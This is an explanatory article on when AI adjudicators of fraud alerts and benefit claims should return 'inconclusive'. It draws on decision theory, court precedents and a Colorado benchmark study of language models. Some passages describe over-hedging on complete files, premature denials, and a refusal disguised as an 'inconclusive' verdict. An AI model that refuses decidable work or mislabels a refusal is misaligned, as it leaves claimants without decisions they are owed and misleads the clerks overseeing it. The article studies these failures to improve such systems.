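# When AI adjudicators should return inconclusive and how to train for it

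## What an inconclusive verdict is

An AI adjudicator applies a rule to the evidence in a case and gives or recommends a verdict. Companies and public bodies use such systems on fraud alerts, reported posts, benefit claims and patients' symptoms. When a case doesn't have enough evidence for a verdict, the system can guess, or it can return "inconclusive" and leave the case open until someone finds out more.

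A customer of an online shop ordered a coat for €180, writes that the parcel never came, and asks for a refund. Under the shop's rule, such a claim is fraudulent if the customer received the parcel. Her file holds the order, the payment, her message, two earlier refund claims from the same year, and the courier's record that the driver checked her identity card at the door on 4 March and that she signed for the coat. The AI adjudicator applies the rule and returns "fraud". Both "fraud" and "no fraud" are decided verdicts, meaning that they settle the case.

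If the delivery record is missing and everything else is the same, the tracking ends when the parcel leaves the depot on the morning of 4 March. Two earlier claims may raise the odds of fraud, but nothing in the file bears on whether this coat reached this customer. The adjudicator should return an inconclusive verdict, which is a verdict that the evidence at hand does not support deciding the case either way. The missing record is an evidence gap, a missing or unresolved fact that could change the verdict. The record might show her signature, or that the driver brought the coat back to the depot.

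Many other facts are missing from the file, such as the driver's name and the weight of the parcel, but they are not gaps because they would not change the outcome. Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) formalize this idea in *Learning When Not to Decide*, a study of AI systems on unemployment benefit claims. They derive a set of requirements R from the law, extract facts F from the case, and define the gap G as the requirements in R that F does not satisfy. A system should decide only when G is empty and otherwise return inconclusive.

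Read literally, the formula counts a requirement that the facts *refute* as a gap, but a refuted requirement often settles a case. For example, if the shop owes refunds only for parcels that never arrived, a signed delivery record defeats the claim. The working procedure in the same study is more accurate. A model flags a requirement when the case doesn't mention it or gives only incomplete information about it, and then judges whether the omission matters to the outcome. The system also may not treat silence as evidence, so an unstated fact stays unknown and favours neither party. Another convention in the study is to accept any statement that nothing else in the file contradicts. This suits benefit claims better than fraud cases, where the customer's own statement is in doubt.

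### Five reasons for withholding a verdict

Researchers call any withheld answer an abstention, whether the system returns "inconclusive" or "I don't know". The term covers at least five situations that call for different next steps.

The plainest is a missing fact, as with the absent delivery record. Somebody should ask the courier for it.

Accounts can also conflict. Suppose the courier recorded leaving the coat on the doorstep at 14:10, but the customer sends doorbell-camera footage from that afternoon in which no driver appears. Both sides have supplied their documents, but the shop still can't tell whether the coat was delivered. It needs new evidence that can help show which account is right, such as the van's location log or a check on the camera's clock. Afane and colleagues instruct their system to treat a conflict between claimant and employer as a critical gap, so that the model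 does not just choose the account that sounds likelier.

In other cases, everyone agrees on the facts but the rule is unclear. The coat arrived two days after the customer filed her claim, and she never withdrew it. The shop's rule doesn't cover whether her silence makes an honest claim fraudulent, and more courier records won't settle it. The policy's owner has to decide, preferably in a way that also applies to future late parcels. Afane and colleagues likewise distinguish problems of interpretation from missing facts. But guidance can turn part of an interpretive question into a factual one. Whether a pay cut was "unreasonable" looks like purely a question of interpretation until an agency's guide lists what to consider, such as whether the employer cut everyone's pay or only this worker's. An investigator can then find out whose pay was cut.

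Sometimes the file is complete, but the model cannot work out the answer. For example, the order went out in three parcels, the courier relabelled one of them at the depot, and the shop had already refunded a scarf. A clerk could trace the coat through these records in ten minutes, but the model loses track of it. The case should go to that clerk, to a stronger model, or back to the same model with more time to reason. The shop should not ask the customer for more documents, because the file already contains the answer. This is easy to confuse with a missing fact, since a model that overlooks a record in a long file will report that the record is not there.

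Finally, the model may decline to give a verdict even though the evidence suffices and it could apply the rule. Its developer may have trained it to avoid accusing named people of crimes, and "fraud" next to a customer's name resembles such an accusation. A human should take the case, and whoever runs the system should change the instructions or the model. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants from its Claude models, allows Claude to keep its reasons for refusing to itself but says it should be open about not helping. Labeling a refusal "inconclusive" would fail that standard and would also send a clerk looking for evidence that the file already contains.

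An AI adjudicator should return an inconclusive verdict only when facts are missing or accounts conflict, because only these are gaps in the evidence. If it uses the same label for an unclear rule, a failure of reasoning or a refusal, its operator can't tell how to respond. In a delivery dispute, for example, the operator wouldn't know whether to write to the courier, amend the policy or replace the model.

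### What a usable inconclusive verdict contains

The bare word "inconclusive" is not much help to the clerk who has to do something next. A usable verdict names the missing fact, explains why it matters under the rule, and identifies who could supply it. For the coat, it might read:

> The verdict is inconclusive because the file has no record of what happened to the parcel after it left the depot on 4 March. The claim is fraudulent only if the customer received the coat; if the driver returned it to the depot, the shop owes her €180. The courier should have the driver's scan and any signature from that day.

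A vaguer output might read, "There are some indicators of possible fraud, but it is difficult to be certain, and further review may be appropriate." That sentence would be equally true of almost any file in the queue, and the clerk can't use it to decide what to request or check.

Being able to check the verdict is, if anything, the stronger reason to require the model to name the missing fact. If the model reports that the file lacks a delivery record and the record is on page nine, the clerk can see at once that the model misread a complete case. A clerk can't check a vague hedge this way. Afane and colleagues require their system to list, with every inconclusive output, the specific requirements that lack support and the information that would resolve them. They cite earlier research showing that human reviewers can catch and override a system's errors, but only when the system signals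 its uncertainty clearly. In fraud work, it also helps to name a likely source for the missing information, because the courier, the customer and the bank each hold different records.

A model can also be right to return inconclusive when one answer is likely, for example when it puts the chance of fraud at 70 percent because of the two earlier claims. How sure a system should be before it decides depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

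### Coverage, calibration and over-hedging

Coverage is the share of cases on which the system gives a decided verdict. If the shop's system receives 200 refund claims, decides 150 and returns inconclusive on 50, its coverage is 75 percent. Coverage does not measure whether the verdicts are right, so a system that guesses on every case has 100 percent coverage.

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose it gives 40 verdicts with 90 percent confidence. If 36 are correct, it is well calibrated at that level, but if only 28 are, it is overconfident, since it was right 70 percent of the time. Calibration concerns how sure a model should be of its answer given the information it has. Afane and colleagues study what they regard as a prior question, whether that information is sufficient. The two are related, because a missing fact should lower a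 model's confidence. But a confidence level doesn't identify the missing fact, so someone who sees only "70 percent" wouldn't know to ask the courier.

Over-hedging means returning inconclusive on cases that the evidence settles. Measuring it requires knowing which cases are complete, meaning that the file contains every fact the verdict depends on. Suppose 120 of the 200 claims are complete and the system returns inconclusive on 18 of them. It over-hedges on 15 percent of the complete cases. Its other 32 inconclusive verdicts fall among the 80 claims with real gaps, so it guessed on the remaining 48. The coverage figure of 75 percent hides both the over-hedging and the guessing. A perfect system would have decided the 120 complete claims and no others, for a coverage of 60 percent.

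Reducing a model's guessing can make its over-hedging worse. On a benchmark of Colorado unemployment claims, Afane and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT 5.2 detailed instructions, including one to answer inconclusive when critical information was missing. Its accuracy rose from 30 to 90 percent on cases with missing facts but fell from 85 to 68 percent on complete cases, as the model began to withhold verdicts on claims it could have decided.

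### What developers ask of their models

Many adjudicators run on general-purpose models, whose behavior already reflects their developers' training. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) announced a new version of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave. The new version has five core values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value includes the model being truthful about its uncertainty. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice, and noted that the model should seek clarification as needed.

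In the earlier version, from October 2025, OpenAI (2025) ranked the possible outcomes of a question from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The order is sensible, but it doesn't show how much worse each outcome is than the one above it, which an adjudicator needs to know. Hedged answers also fit adjudication poorly. "I think this is fraud" may be a fair thing to tell someone in a conversation, but the shop must either pay the €180 or keep it. The same text also listed insufficient information and shaky reasoning as a single type of uncertainty. This probably does little harm in a chatbot, but an adjudicator needs to separate the two, because a case with insufficient information should go to the courier and one with shaky reasoning should go to a better model.

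One of OpenAI's examples from that version comes close to a usable inconclusive verdict. A user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the medicine is for. OpenAI marked two replies as violations, one that guessed ibuprofen and one that said only that the model could not answer. It approved a reply that explained that the model could not read the label and asked for the name of the medication, which tells the user what is missing and how to supply it. In another example, about why one company wants to buy another, OpenAI marked a reply as a violation because it said little more than that the question was hard to answer.

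Anthropic also asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge where relevant, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, but warns against wishy-washy answers when caution is unnecessary, needless caveats, and more clarifying questions than a simple task requires. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, as Newsroom America reports. Anthropic says on the web page of *Claude’s Constitution* that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document's ideals, and that it wrote the text for its general-access models and some of its specialised models do not fully fit it.

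Whoever sets up the adjudicator still has to allow it to return "inconclusive." OpenAI's 2025 Spec gives an example in which a developer wants translated code and nothing else, so the model delivers the code without asking which software environment will run it. A model whose instructions permit only "fraud" or "no fraud" is in much the same position. If the shop wants to hear about the missing delivery record, the permitted outputs have to include "inconclusive" and a field for the reason.

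## Deciding when inconclusive is the right verdict

An adjudicator that may return "inconclusive" needs a rule for when to do so. The simplest rule is to pick the verdict with the lowest expected loss.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability, given everything in the file, that the customer who ordered the coat is committing fraud. The loss is A for a wrong accusation, M for a missed fraud, and R for an inconclusive verdict, where R covers everything that happens to the case afterwards. A correct verdict of fraud or no fraud has zero loss.

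An accusation is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p)A. Clearing the customer is wrong with probability p, so its expected loss is pM. An inconclusive verdict has a loss of R whether or not she is honest. Accusing her has a lower expected loss than returning inconclusive when (1 − p)A < R, or p > 1 − R/A. The same is true of clearing her when pM < R, or p < R/M. The system should return inconclusive when p is between those two thresholds.

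Suppose that A = 100, M = 20 and R = 5. The units don't matter, because only the ratios R/A and R/M enter the rule. The system should accuse when p is above 0.95 and clear when p is below 0.25. For the customer with two earlier refund claims and no delivery record, the model estimated a 70 percent chance of fraud. Accusing her has an expected loss of 30, clearing her 14, and returning inconclusive 5. The system should therefore return inconclusive, even though she is probably guilty by the model's estimate.

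The thresholds differ because falsely accusing a customer is worse than wrongly clearing her. The system can clear her when it estimates a more than 75 percent chance that she is honest, but it can accuse her only when it estimates a more than 95 percent chance that she is guilty.

Both thresholds move as R rises:

| R | Clear if p is below | Accuse if p is above | Verdict at p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
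| 1 | 0.05 | 0.99 | Inconclusive |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.95 | Inconclusive |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | Inconclusive |
| 15 | 0.75 | 0.85 | Clear |
| 16.7 | 0.83 | 0.83 | Clear |

The middle zone disappears when the thresholds meet, at R = AM/(A + M), which here is 2,000/120, or about 16.7. If review costs more than that, inconclusive is never the cheapest verdict, and the system accuses if p exceeds A/(A + M), about 0.83, and clears everyone else. The shop should then pay the €180 even to some customers it believes are probably lying, because a wrong accusation costs five times as much as a missed fraud.

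### Chow's reject option

C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that recognize printed characters, gave the classic form of this rule in 1970. Such a machine can reject a smudged character and leave it to a person, which researchers still call the reject option. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out Chow's rule for two classes. Every error carries a penalty of 1 and every rejection a penalty of c. The machine picks the first class when the probability of that class is above 1 − c, picks the second when the probability of the first is below c, and otherwise rejects. If c = 0.2, it needs more than 80 percent confidence to pick either class. This is the shop's rule with A = M = 1 and R = c. The middle zone vanishes at c = 0.5, because the expected penalty for a random guess is also 0.5.

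Later researchers kept the rule but loosened its assumptions. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which the cost of rejecting varies by case. This suits adjudication, where one gap in the evidence might take a phone call to close and another a month of letters. Developers can also use these costs to set rewards during training.

The derivation also applies to an AI adjudicator, because it makes no assumption about where p comes from. But it does assume that the model is well calibrated. If a model is right on only 85 percent of the files where it reports 97 percent confidence in fraud, following the rule means accusing at a true expected loss of 15 per case, compared with 5 for an inconclusive verdict. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues showed that Chow's rule performs badly when the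 probability estimates contain significant errors, and proposed separate thresholds for each class.

But an adjudicator only has to determine which side of each threshold a case falls on, so errors in p matter most for cases near a threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that when the threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true value is 0.88 or 0.96.

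The costs are hard to know too. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that people who run classifiers usually don't know them, and describes a method by Pietraszek that limits the share of cases on which the classifier abstains, then minimizes the cost of errors within that limit. A fraud manager who can't estimate the cost of a wrong accusation probably knows how many files her clerks can review in a day. But such a limit depends on staffing rather than on the evidence in the files. If the courier's computers go down for a week, far more files will lack a delivery record, and a system held to its usual limit will have to guess on some of them.

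### What an inconclusive verdict costs

R is easy to underestimate because an inconclusive verdict doesn't accuse or pay anyone. Forensic scientists disagree about whether to count such a verdict as an error. R has at least three parts, and the shop's figure of 5 might break down as follows.

An inconclusive verdict most obviously takes up the clerk's time. She has to read the file, write to the courier and read the reply, which we can count as 2. This figure can rise quickly when many cases need the same attention. Afane and colleagues report that US unemployment systems broke down during the pandemic mainly because fact-finding became the bottleneck. In a full queue, each inconclusive verdict also delays the cases behind it.

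The delay also harms the person judged. The customer waits for her €180 and perhaps can't order anything else while the claim is open. We can count this harm as 1, though it would be much more for someone waiting for rent money. The shop is likely to underestimate it because the customer bears it, and the shop even gains a little by holding the money in the meantime. If the shop counts only its own costs, it will set R too low and leave too many honest customers waiting.

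The last part is the reviewer's own errors. If 1 percent of reviewed cases end in a wrong accusation and 5 percent in a missed fraud, these errors add 0.01 × 100 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 at the costs above. The reviewer's errors may also resemble the model's. Afane and colleagues cite automation bias, the tendency of people to rely too heavily on an algorithm's suggestion. If the screen shows "inconclusive, fraud 70 percent", the clerk may treat the 70 percent as a finding and repeat the model's judgment, so the shop pays for a review without getting an independent opinion.

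### Whether anything is left to find

Suppose two claims for lost coats both have p = 0.5. In the first, the courier has a signed delivery record and will send it on request. In the second, the courier has already sent everything it holds, the driver remembers nothing, the doorbell camera was off, and the customer has answered every question. The cost rule seems to treat the two claims alike because p is the same.

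The two cases differ in R, the expected loss from an inconclusive verdict. Clearing either customer today has an expected loss of 10. In the first case R is 5, with 3 from time and delay and 2 from the errors that remain after review. In the second, time and delay again add 3, but the clerk still faces even odds after review. Her best option is then to clear the customer, at an expected loss of 10, so R is 13. The system should ask for the record in the first case and clear the customer immediately in the second.

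In decision theory, the value of information is the reduction in expected loss from gathering evidence before deciding. It is 8 in the first case, because the record cuts the expected cost of error from 10 to 2, and the shop pays 3 to get the record. In the second case the value is zero. Most real cases fall between these two, since the courier may or may not answer. If it answers with probability q, the expected cost of asking is 3 + 2q + 10(1 − q), which is below 10 when q is above 0.375. So the shop should write to a courier that answers half its letters, but not to one that answers only a quarter.

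Information can also change the probability of fraud without helping the shop decide. Suppose the only record left to request is the van's location log. If the customer received the coat, the log has a 90 percent chance of showing a stop on her street. If she didn't, the chance is 30 percent, because the van often delivers to her neighbors. Starting from even odds, a stop raises the probability of fraud to 0.75 and no stop lowers it to about 0.13. With nothing further to request, the shop would accuse her only above 0.83, so it clears her in both cases. The log isn't an evidence gap, because nothing in it could change the verdict.

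Both claims have p = 0.5, but the second has much more of what the economist John Maynard Keynes called weight, meaning the amount of relevant evidence. He distinguished weight from the balance of the evidence, meaning how far it favors one side. New evidence can raise or lower a probability, but on Keynes's account it always adds weight. Some philosophers doubt this, because new evidence can reveal how little one knew. For example, the courier might reply that a second driver handled the parcel and that nobody has spoken to him.

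Lawyers often use "weight" to mean what Keynes called balance, which causes confusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* distinguishes probative value, sufficiency and degree of completeness. A probability alone doesn't show how complete the evidence is, which is the main reason an AI adjudicator shouldn't return inconclusive merely because that probability is near 0.5.

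Having little evidence isn't enough to justify an inconclusive verdict either. The file on a claim for an €8 scarf might contain almost nothing, but if few customers lie about scarves and writing to the courier costs more than the scarf, the shop should refund the customer and close the case.

### The case for always deciding

Courts have long handled missing evidence, mostly without an inconclusive verdict. They use a standard of proof, which sets how convincing the evidence must be, and a burden of proof, which determines who loses if the evidence falls short. In an ordinary English civil case, the party with the burden must show that its account is more likely than not.

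The cost rule gives one way to read these standards. If an adjudicator can't return inconclusive, it should find against someone when p exceeds A/(A + M). That threshold is 0.5 when the two errors are equally bad, as in the civil standard, and about 0.91 when a wrong conviction is ten times as bad as a wrong acquittal. A court that must decide therefore acts as though R were too high for inconclusive to be the best verdict at any value of p.

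There are good reasons for such a duty. People who bring a dispute want it to end, and leaving it open usually favors whoever already has the money. As long as the coat claim is inconclusive, the shop keeps the €180, so the customer has in effect lost without receiving a decision she could appeal. An adjudicator allowed to withhold verdicts might also do so in cases that are merely difficult or unpopular.

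The best-known statement of the duty is article 4 of the French Civil Code, which is still in force. Criminocorpus' *Le Code civil* (2023) reproduces the 1803 text, under which judges can face prosecution for denial of justice if they use missing or unclear law as an excuse not to rule. The article concerns gaps in the law, like the one the late parcel exposed in the shop's fraud rule. French judges can't refuse to rule because the facts are unclear either, but in those cases they can use the burden of proof to decide.

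Whether an AI adjudicator should fill a gap in the law is a separate dispute. In an abstract posted by Solum (2026) in *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication*, Eric Alston and William Lehr argue that some cases stay open even after everyone agrees on the facts, because the legal standard doesn't determine whether they meet it. They would leave the final judgment in such cases to humans, however capable AI becomes. A reader can accept that more evidence won't resolve these cases without agreeing that humans should always decide them.

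Judges have sometimes declined to decide a case, which is known in Latin as *non liquet* ("it is not clear"). Gellius, in *Noctes Atticae* (translated 1927), describes doing this as a young judge in second-century Rome. A man of excellent reputation claimed repayment of a loan but had no documents or witnesses, and the alleged borrower was a known liar. Experienced advocates told Gellius to dismiss the claim for lack of proof. The philosopher Favorinus told him to believe the better man. Gellius thought it presumptuous to condemn someone on character rather than evidence, but he couldn't bring himself to acquit. He swore that the matter was not clear to him, which released him from giving a decision.

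The judge's story is sympathetic, and he was right to distrust the character evidence, which is about as useful as two earlier refund claims are for deciding whether this coat arrived. But he names nothing that anyone could still have found out, and he used the adjournment to consult a philosopher. Under the cost rule, his advocate friends had the stronger argument.

In a modern example from international law, the International Court of Justice said it could not "conclude definitively" whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons in extreme self-defence, with its survival at stake. The Court cited the state of international law at the time and the facts at its disposal. The judges split seven to seven on this conclusion, and the president's casting vote adopted it as part of *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), an advisory opinion for the UN General Assembly.

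In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Higgins*, Higgins (1996) objected that *non liquet* "is no part of the Court's jurisprudence". She argued that when legal principles seem to conflict, the judge's job is to decide which one applies. Her objection is strongest against the Court's doubts about the law. On the facts, she agreed with the other judges that nobody had persuasively explained when a state might need the supposedly "clean" and precise nuclear weapons. The Court cited both the law and the facts in one sentence, which left it unclear whether better facts would have allowed an answer.

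### Scotland's third verdict

Until recently, Scottish criminal courts could return "guilty", "not guilty" or "not proven". "Not proven" was an acquittal with the same legal effect as "not guilty". It ended the trial and did not prompt anyone to look for more evidence, so in an adjudicator's terms it was a decided verdict, even though its name sounds inconclusive.

The Scottish Parliament's *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025* abolished the not proven verdict for criminal trials starting on or after 1 January 2026. A conviction now also requires two-thirds of the 15 jurors instead of a simple majority. In the Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict*, Justice Secretary Angela Constance gave the reasons for abolition: the verdict had no statutory definition, many people misunderstood it, it denied complainers closure and it could leave a stigma on the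 accused. The Law Society of Scotland defended the verdict in *Concerns remain as new era begins with not proven abolition* (2025) as a longstanding safeguard against miscarriages of justice.

The abolition of "not proven" is weak evidence against inconclusive verdicts in general, because "not proven" lacked the definition and next step that a usable inconclusive verdict has. The stigma it carried is a more serious warning. If a customer's account shows "fraud check: inconclusive" for two years, the next clerk or model may read it as a mild form of guilt. R should include that harm, which the shop can reduce by deleting the label once the case closes.

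### Does a burden of proof make inconclusive unnecessary?

A defender of the duty to decide could argue that the burden of proof already covers missing evidence. The shop alleges fraud, so it must prove fraud. Without a delivery record it has no proof, so the system should return "no fraud". The usual reply is that the burden of proof determines who loses once fact-finding is finished, but not whether it is finished. Two decisions of the House of Lords, which was then the UK's highest court, help to test this reply.

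The first case, *Rhesa Shipping Co SA v Edmonds (The Popi M)* (1985), concerned a ship that sank in calm seas after water burst in through her hull. Her owners claimed on their insurance and blamed a collision with a submarine, while the insurers blamed wear and tear. The trial judge thought both explanations extremely improbable, but felt that he had to choose between them and chose the submarine. Lord Brandon held that this was a mistake, because a judge is "not bound always to make a finding one way or the other". If the judge remains in doubt, the party with the burden of proof loses, which here meant the owners. It was right to decide the case on the burden of proof because the ship lay in deep water, the court had already heard a mass of expert evidence, and no more evidence was going to emerge.

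Lord Sumption (2018), in a judgment on damaged cargo, observed that courts very rarely decide facts on the burden of proof, because the trial judge can usually find some persuasive evidence, however slight, for one side. That may be tolerable when the judge has heard the witnesses. A model that must choose between "fraud" and "no fraud" will also rely on slight evidence, which in the coat case would be the two earlier claims.

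The second decision is closer to an AI adjudicator's work. Thomas Kerr, who lived on benefits in Northern Ireland, took responsibility for his brother's funeral in 1999 and claimed a payment towards it. The rules excluded him if another sibling had been in equally close contact with the dead man and was not on a qualifying benefit. The family had been estranged for over 20 years, and Kerr did not know whether his surviving brother and sister were on benefits. The appeal tribunal put the burden of proof on him and ruled against him.

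The House of Lords reversed this reasoning in *Kerr v Department for Social Development (Northern Ireland)* (2004). Lady Hale described a benefit claim as a cooperative investigation, in which the first question is whether each side has done its part. The department could have looked up the siblings in its own records if it had their names and dates of birth, but it never asked Kerr for the dates. She held that the department could not defeat his claim by relying on its own failure to ask. Who bears the burden of proof matters only when both sides have done everything they reasonably could and the fact is still unknown.

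That strongly supports the reply. The tribunal decided the case too early because it applied a burden of proof while an obtainable fact was still missing. An AI adjudicator in the same position in 1999 should have returned inconclusive and asked for two dates of birth.

*Kerr* also shows a limit to the reply. The judges ordered the department to pay rather than send the case back for someone to check the records, which Lord Hope noted nobody had suggested. By then nearly five years had passed, and Kerr had paid the undertaker in instalments with a friend's help. So an unfinished investigation can still justify a decided verdict against the side that failed to investigate. The cost rule supports much the same result, since another round of letters would have further delayed a case that had already taken far too long.

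The reply is also weaker when the adjudicator can't get more evidence. A civil judge mostly works with what the parties bring, and at some point the evidence closes. If an operator uses an AI system to review a closed file, an inconclusive verdict can't lead to more evidence, so the system should apply the burden of proof, as the court did with the sunken ship. Like the department, a shop or a benefits agency can usually still ask for more evidence.

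Neither decision gives a test for when an investigation is complete, and there is nearly always someone else to ask. The value of information helps, but an operator also needs a deadline, or the decision can be put off indefinitely. The shop might give the courier ten days to produce a missing record. Until then, the AI adjudicator returns inconclusive and names that record. After that, the shop treats the record as unobtainable and the case goes to whoever applies the burden of proof.

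The shop then has to know who bears the burden of proof on each question. Suppose the shop must prove delivery before it calls the claim fraudulent, and the customer must prove non-delivery before she gets her money. If the courier provides no information, neither can prove their case, so the shop can't call her claim fraudulent, but she doesn't get her €180 back. A shop that finds this unfair should take on the burden of proof for refunds as well, and write that into its rule before the next parcel goes missing.

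## Benefit claims and legal triage

In Colorado, a person who loses a job can claim unemployment benefits if they earned enough beforehand and lost the job through no fault of their own. The claimant explains why the job ended, and the former employer receives a form on which to give its account. An adjudicator at the state's labor department reads both accounts, then either decides the claim or sends questions to one or both sides. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports that this fact-finding can take weeks.

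An AI adjudicator could save weeks by deciding at once, but a wrong denial leaves someone without income, and a wrong approval creates a debt the agency may later collect. In Michigan, an automated system falsely accused more than 20,000 claimants of fraud. An agency therefore needs to know whether a system can tell a complete file from an incomplete one.

### The Colorado benchmark

Afane and colleagues at Stanford built a test of this with the Colorado department, which gave them the internal guide that teaches its adjudicators which facts each type of claim requires. They used the guide and state law to write 250 questions. Some concern the law in general, while others describe a worker who quit, was dismissed for misconduct, or may not be available for a new job. The researchers withheld between one and four critical facts from 56 percent of the questions, so the right answer to those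 is inconclusive. The remaining 44 percent include every necessary fact.

The systems tested were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 and NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering questions about uploaded documents. Every system received the same statutes, regulations and official guidance with each question. The table gives the percentage of right answers, first with a standard prompt and then with detailed instructions on when to withhold a verdict.

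| System | Complete, standard prompt | Inconclusive, standard prompt | Complete, detailed instructions | Inconclusive, detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 84 | 8 | 90 | 44 |
| Gemini 3 | 90 | 15 | 88 | 65 |
| GPT 5.2 | 85 | 30 | 68 | 90 |
| NotebookLM | 90 | 8 | – | – |

With the standard prompt, the four systems averaged 15 percent on the inconclusive cases, and they did better when more facts were missing. GPT 5.2 withheld a verdict in 70 percent of the cases that lacked four facts, while Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM withheld one in only 7 percent of the cases that lacked a single fact. A file with one gap looks almost complete, and a busy human reviewer is also most likely to approve that kind of file without checking closely.

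The mix of wrongful denials and approvals varied by model. Sonnet 4.5 declared the claimant ineligible in 94 of the 139 inconclusive cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact, and approved roughly a quarter. The four systems also did somewhat better on complete files where the claimant was ineligible (90 to 96 percent) than on those where the claimant was eligible (75 to 91 percent), which suggests they lean towards denial even when nothing is missing. Denying a claim because nobody has asked for a fact repeats the mistake that the House of Lords corrected in Thomas Kerr's funeral payment case.

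The 15 percent figure needs a caveat because the standard prompt called for a "clear determination" in one paragraph and never mentioned that the system could answer inconclusive. Some of the guessing probably came from following that prompt. The result still matters, since many offices would write a similar prompt, but the figures with detailed instructions are a better guide to what the models could do.

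### Asking the model to hold back

The detailed instructions told each model to return an inconclusive verdict when critical facts were missing, and to check every statutory requirement, deadline and threshold. They also told it to assume that the claimant was available for work and had earned enough, unless the file stated otherwise. Without that assumption, a cautious model could have found a gap in nearly every question.

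With these instructions, GPT 5.2 made about 83 fewer premature decisions but about 19 more errors on complete claims, mainly by withholding verdicts it could have given. Many agencies would accept that trade. It is a bad one only if a needless inquiry does more than four times the harm of a premature decision, which could be true when the inquiry delays someone's rent money by weeks.

Afane and colleagues call this the determination–deferral tradeoff, but the table shows that its size depends heavily on the model. Gemini 3 gained 50 points on inconclusive cases and lost 2 on complete ones. Sonnet 4.5 improved on both, though it still guessed in more than half of the inconclusive cases.

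The researchers also tried five established prompting methods on GPT 5.2, on top of the same detailed instructions. In one, the model reasons in explicit steps, and in another, several copies of it debate the answer. Accuracy on inconclusive cases was between 49 and 64 percent, well below the 90 percent achieved with the instructions alone, while accuracy on complete cases was mostly higher. Perhaps a model that reasons for longer finds more ways to explain away a missing fact, but the study didn't test this. When the researchers added an instruction to these methods to look for gaps first, accuracy rose to between 84 and 96 percent on inconclusive cases but fell to between 50 and 74 percent on complete ones.

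### How a requirement checklist works

The study's own method, SPEC (Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists), splits the work so that no single prompt has to determine what facts the law requires, whether the file contains them and who wins. In one of the paper's cases, a worker quit on 15 May, within a week of the employer cutting their pay from $35 to $25 an hour. The employer called the cut permanent and blamed budget constraints. The local going rate for the job is $32 to $38.

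SPEC first retrieves every relevant passage from the statutes and the guide, in full and word for word, without drawing conclusions. A planning model then writes instructions for the later stages, tailored to the question.

A first agent (a model with its own narrow task) turns the passages into a checklist of statutory requirements, factors to consider and principles from case law. In the pay-cut case, the two requirements are that the cut was unreasonable and that the worker objected to it and did not accept the new terms. Whether the cut was unreasonable depends on several factors in the guide, which also go on the checklist.

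A second agent compares each item with the file. If the file satisfies the item, the agent must quote the passage that does so. Otherwise it marks the item unaddressed and judges whether the gap is critical or the item simply doesn't apply. It works under some specific rules. A finding about severity needs facts about frequency, extent and intent, for example, and a mention of a contract doesn't establish that anyone broke it. For the pay cut, a checklist filled in by hand might look like this:

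| Item from the guide | What the file contains | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Did the cut hit only this worker? | Nothing | Unaddressed, critical |
| Did similar workers accept it? | Nothing | Unaddressed, critical |
| The employer's finances | "budget constraints" | Satisfied |
| Economic conditions | Only the local pay range | Unaddressed, perhaps not critical |
| Lost overtime or shift pay | The cut was to the hourly rate | Not relevant |
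| Did the worker object and refuse the new terms? | Resignation within a week | Unaddressed, critical |

A third agent supervises. It can overturn a "satisfied" mark that is legally too weak, and it can clear a gap if the missing fact follows reasonably from the file or wouldn't affect the outcome. It would be useful on the last row of the table. Resigning within days looks like a refusal of the new terms, but the worker may have spent most of that week working at $25 an hour without complaint. A supervisor could reasonably infer an objection or decline to. Even if it infers one, nobody yet knows whether the employer cut everyone's pay.

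If no critical gap remains, SPEC decides the claim and cites the law; otherwise, it returns inconclusive and names what is missing. Here, an adjudicator would ask the employer which workers' pay it cut and ask the worker what they said about the cut. Even with the checklist, the system has to judge what counts as an objection, but the adjudicator can now see where it made that judgment and disagree with it.

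In another case from the paper, an employer dismissed a worker for using a non-prescribed controlled substance at work. The statute sets five requirements, and the models reached the right verdict when given facts for all five. When the researchers removed the facts for one requirement, the standard models still decided the case, while SPEC returned inconclusive and identified what was missing.

### How far to trust the 89 percent

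SPEC got 89 percent right on both complete and inconclusive cases. It ran on Sonnet 4.5, so the fairest comparison is with Sonnet 4.5 under the detailed instructions, which scored 90 percent on complete cases and 44 percent on inconclusive ones. The checklist therefore doubled accuracy on inconclusive cases and lowered it by one point on complete ones. Its accuracy was at least 83 percent however many facts were missing.

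The researchers then tested versions of the method with parts removed. Accuracy on inconclusive cases fell to 83 percent when fixed prompts replaced the planner's tailored ones, and to 75 percent when one agent did all three jobs. Merging the first two agents gave 73 percent, and merging the second with the supervisor gave 70 percent. These results support keeping all three jobs separate, but they are too close to rank the agents, although Afane and colleagues conclude that the supervisor contributes most. The difference between 70 and 75 percent is about seven cases, and the two-agent versions did no better than the single agent.

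The underlying model also matters. SPEC leaned towards deciding on Gemini 3 and towards withholding a decision on GPT 5.2, so an agency that switches models would have to measure both kinds of error again.

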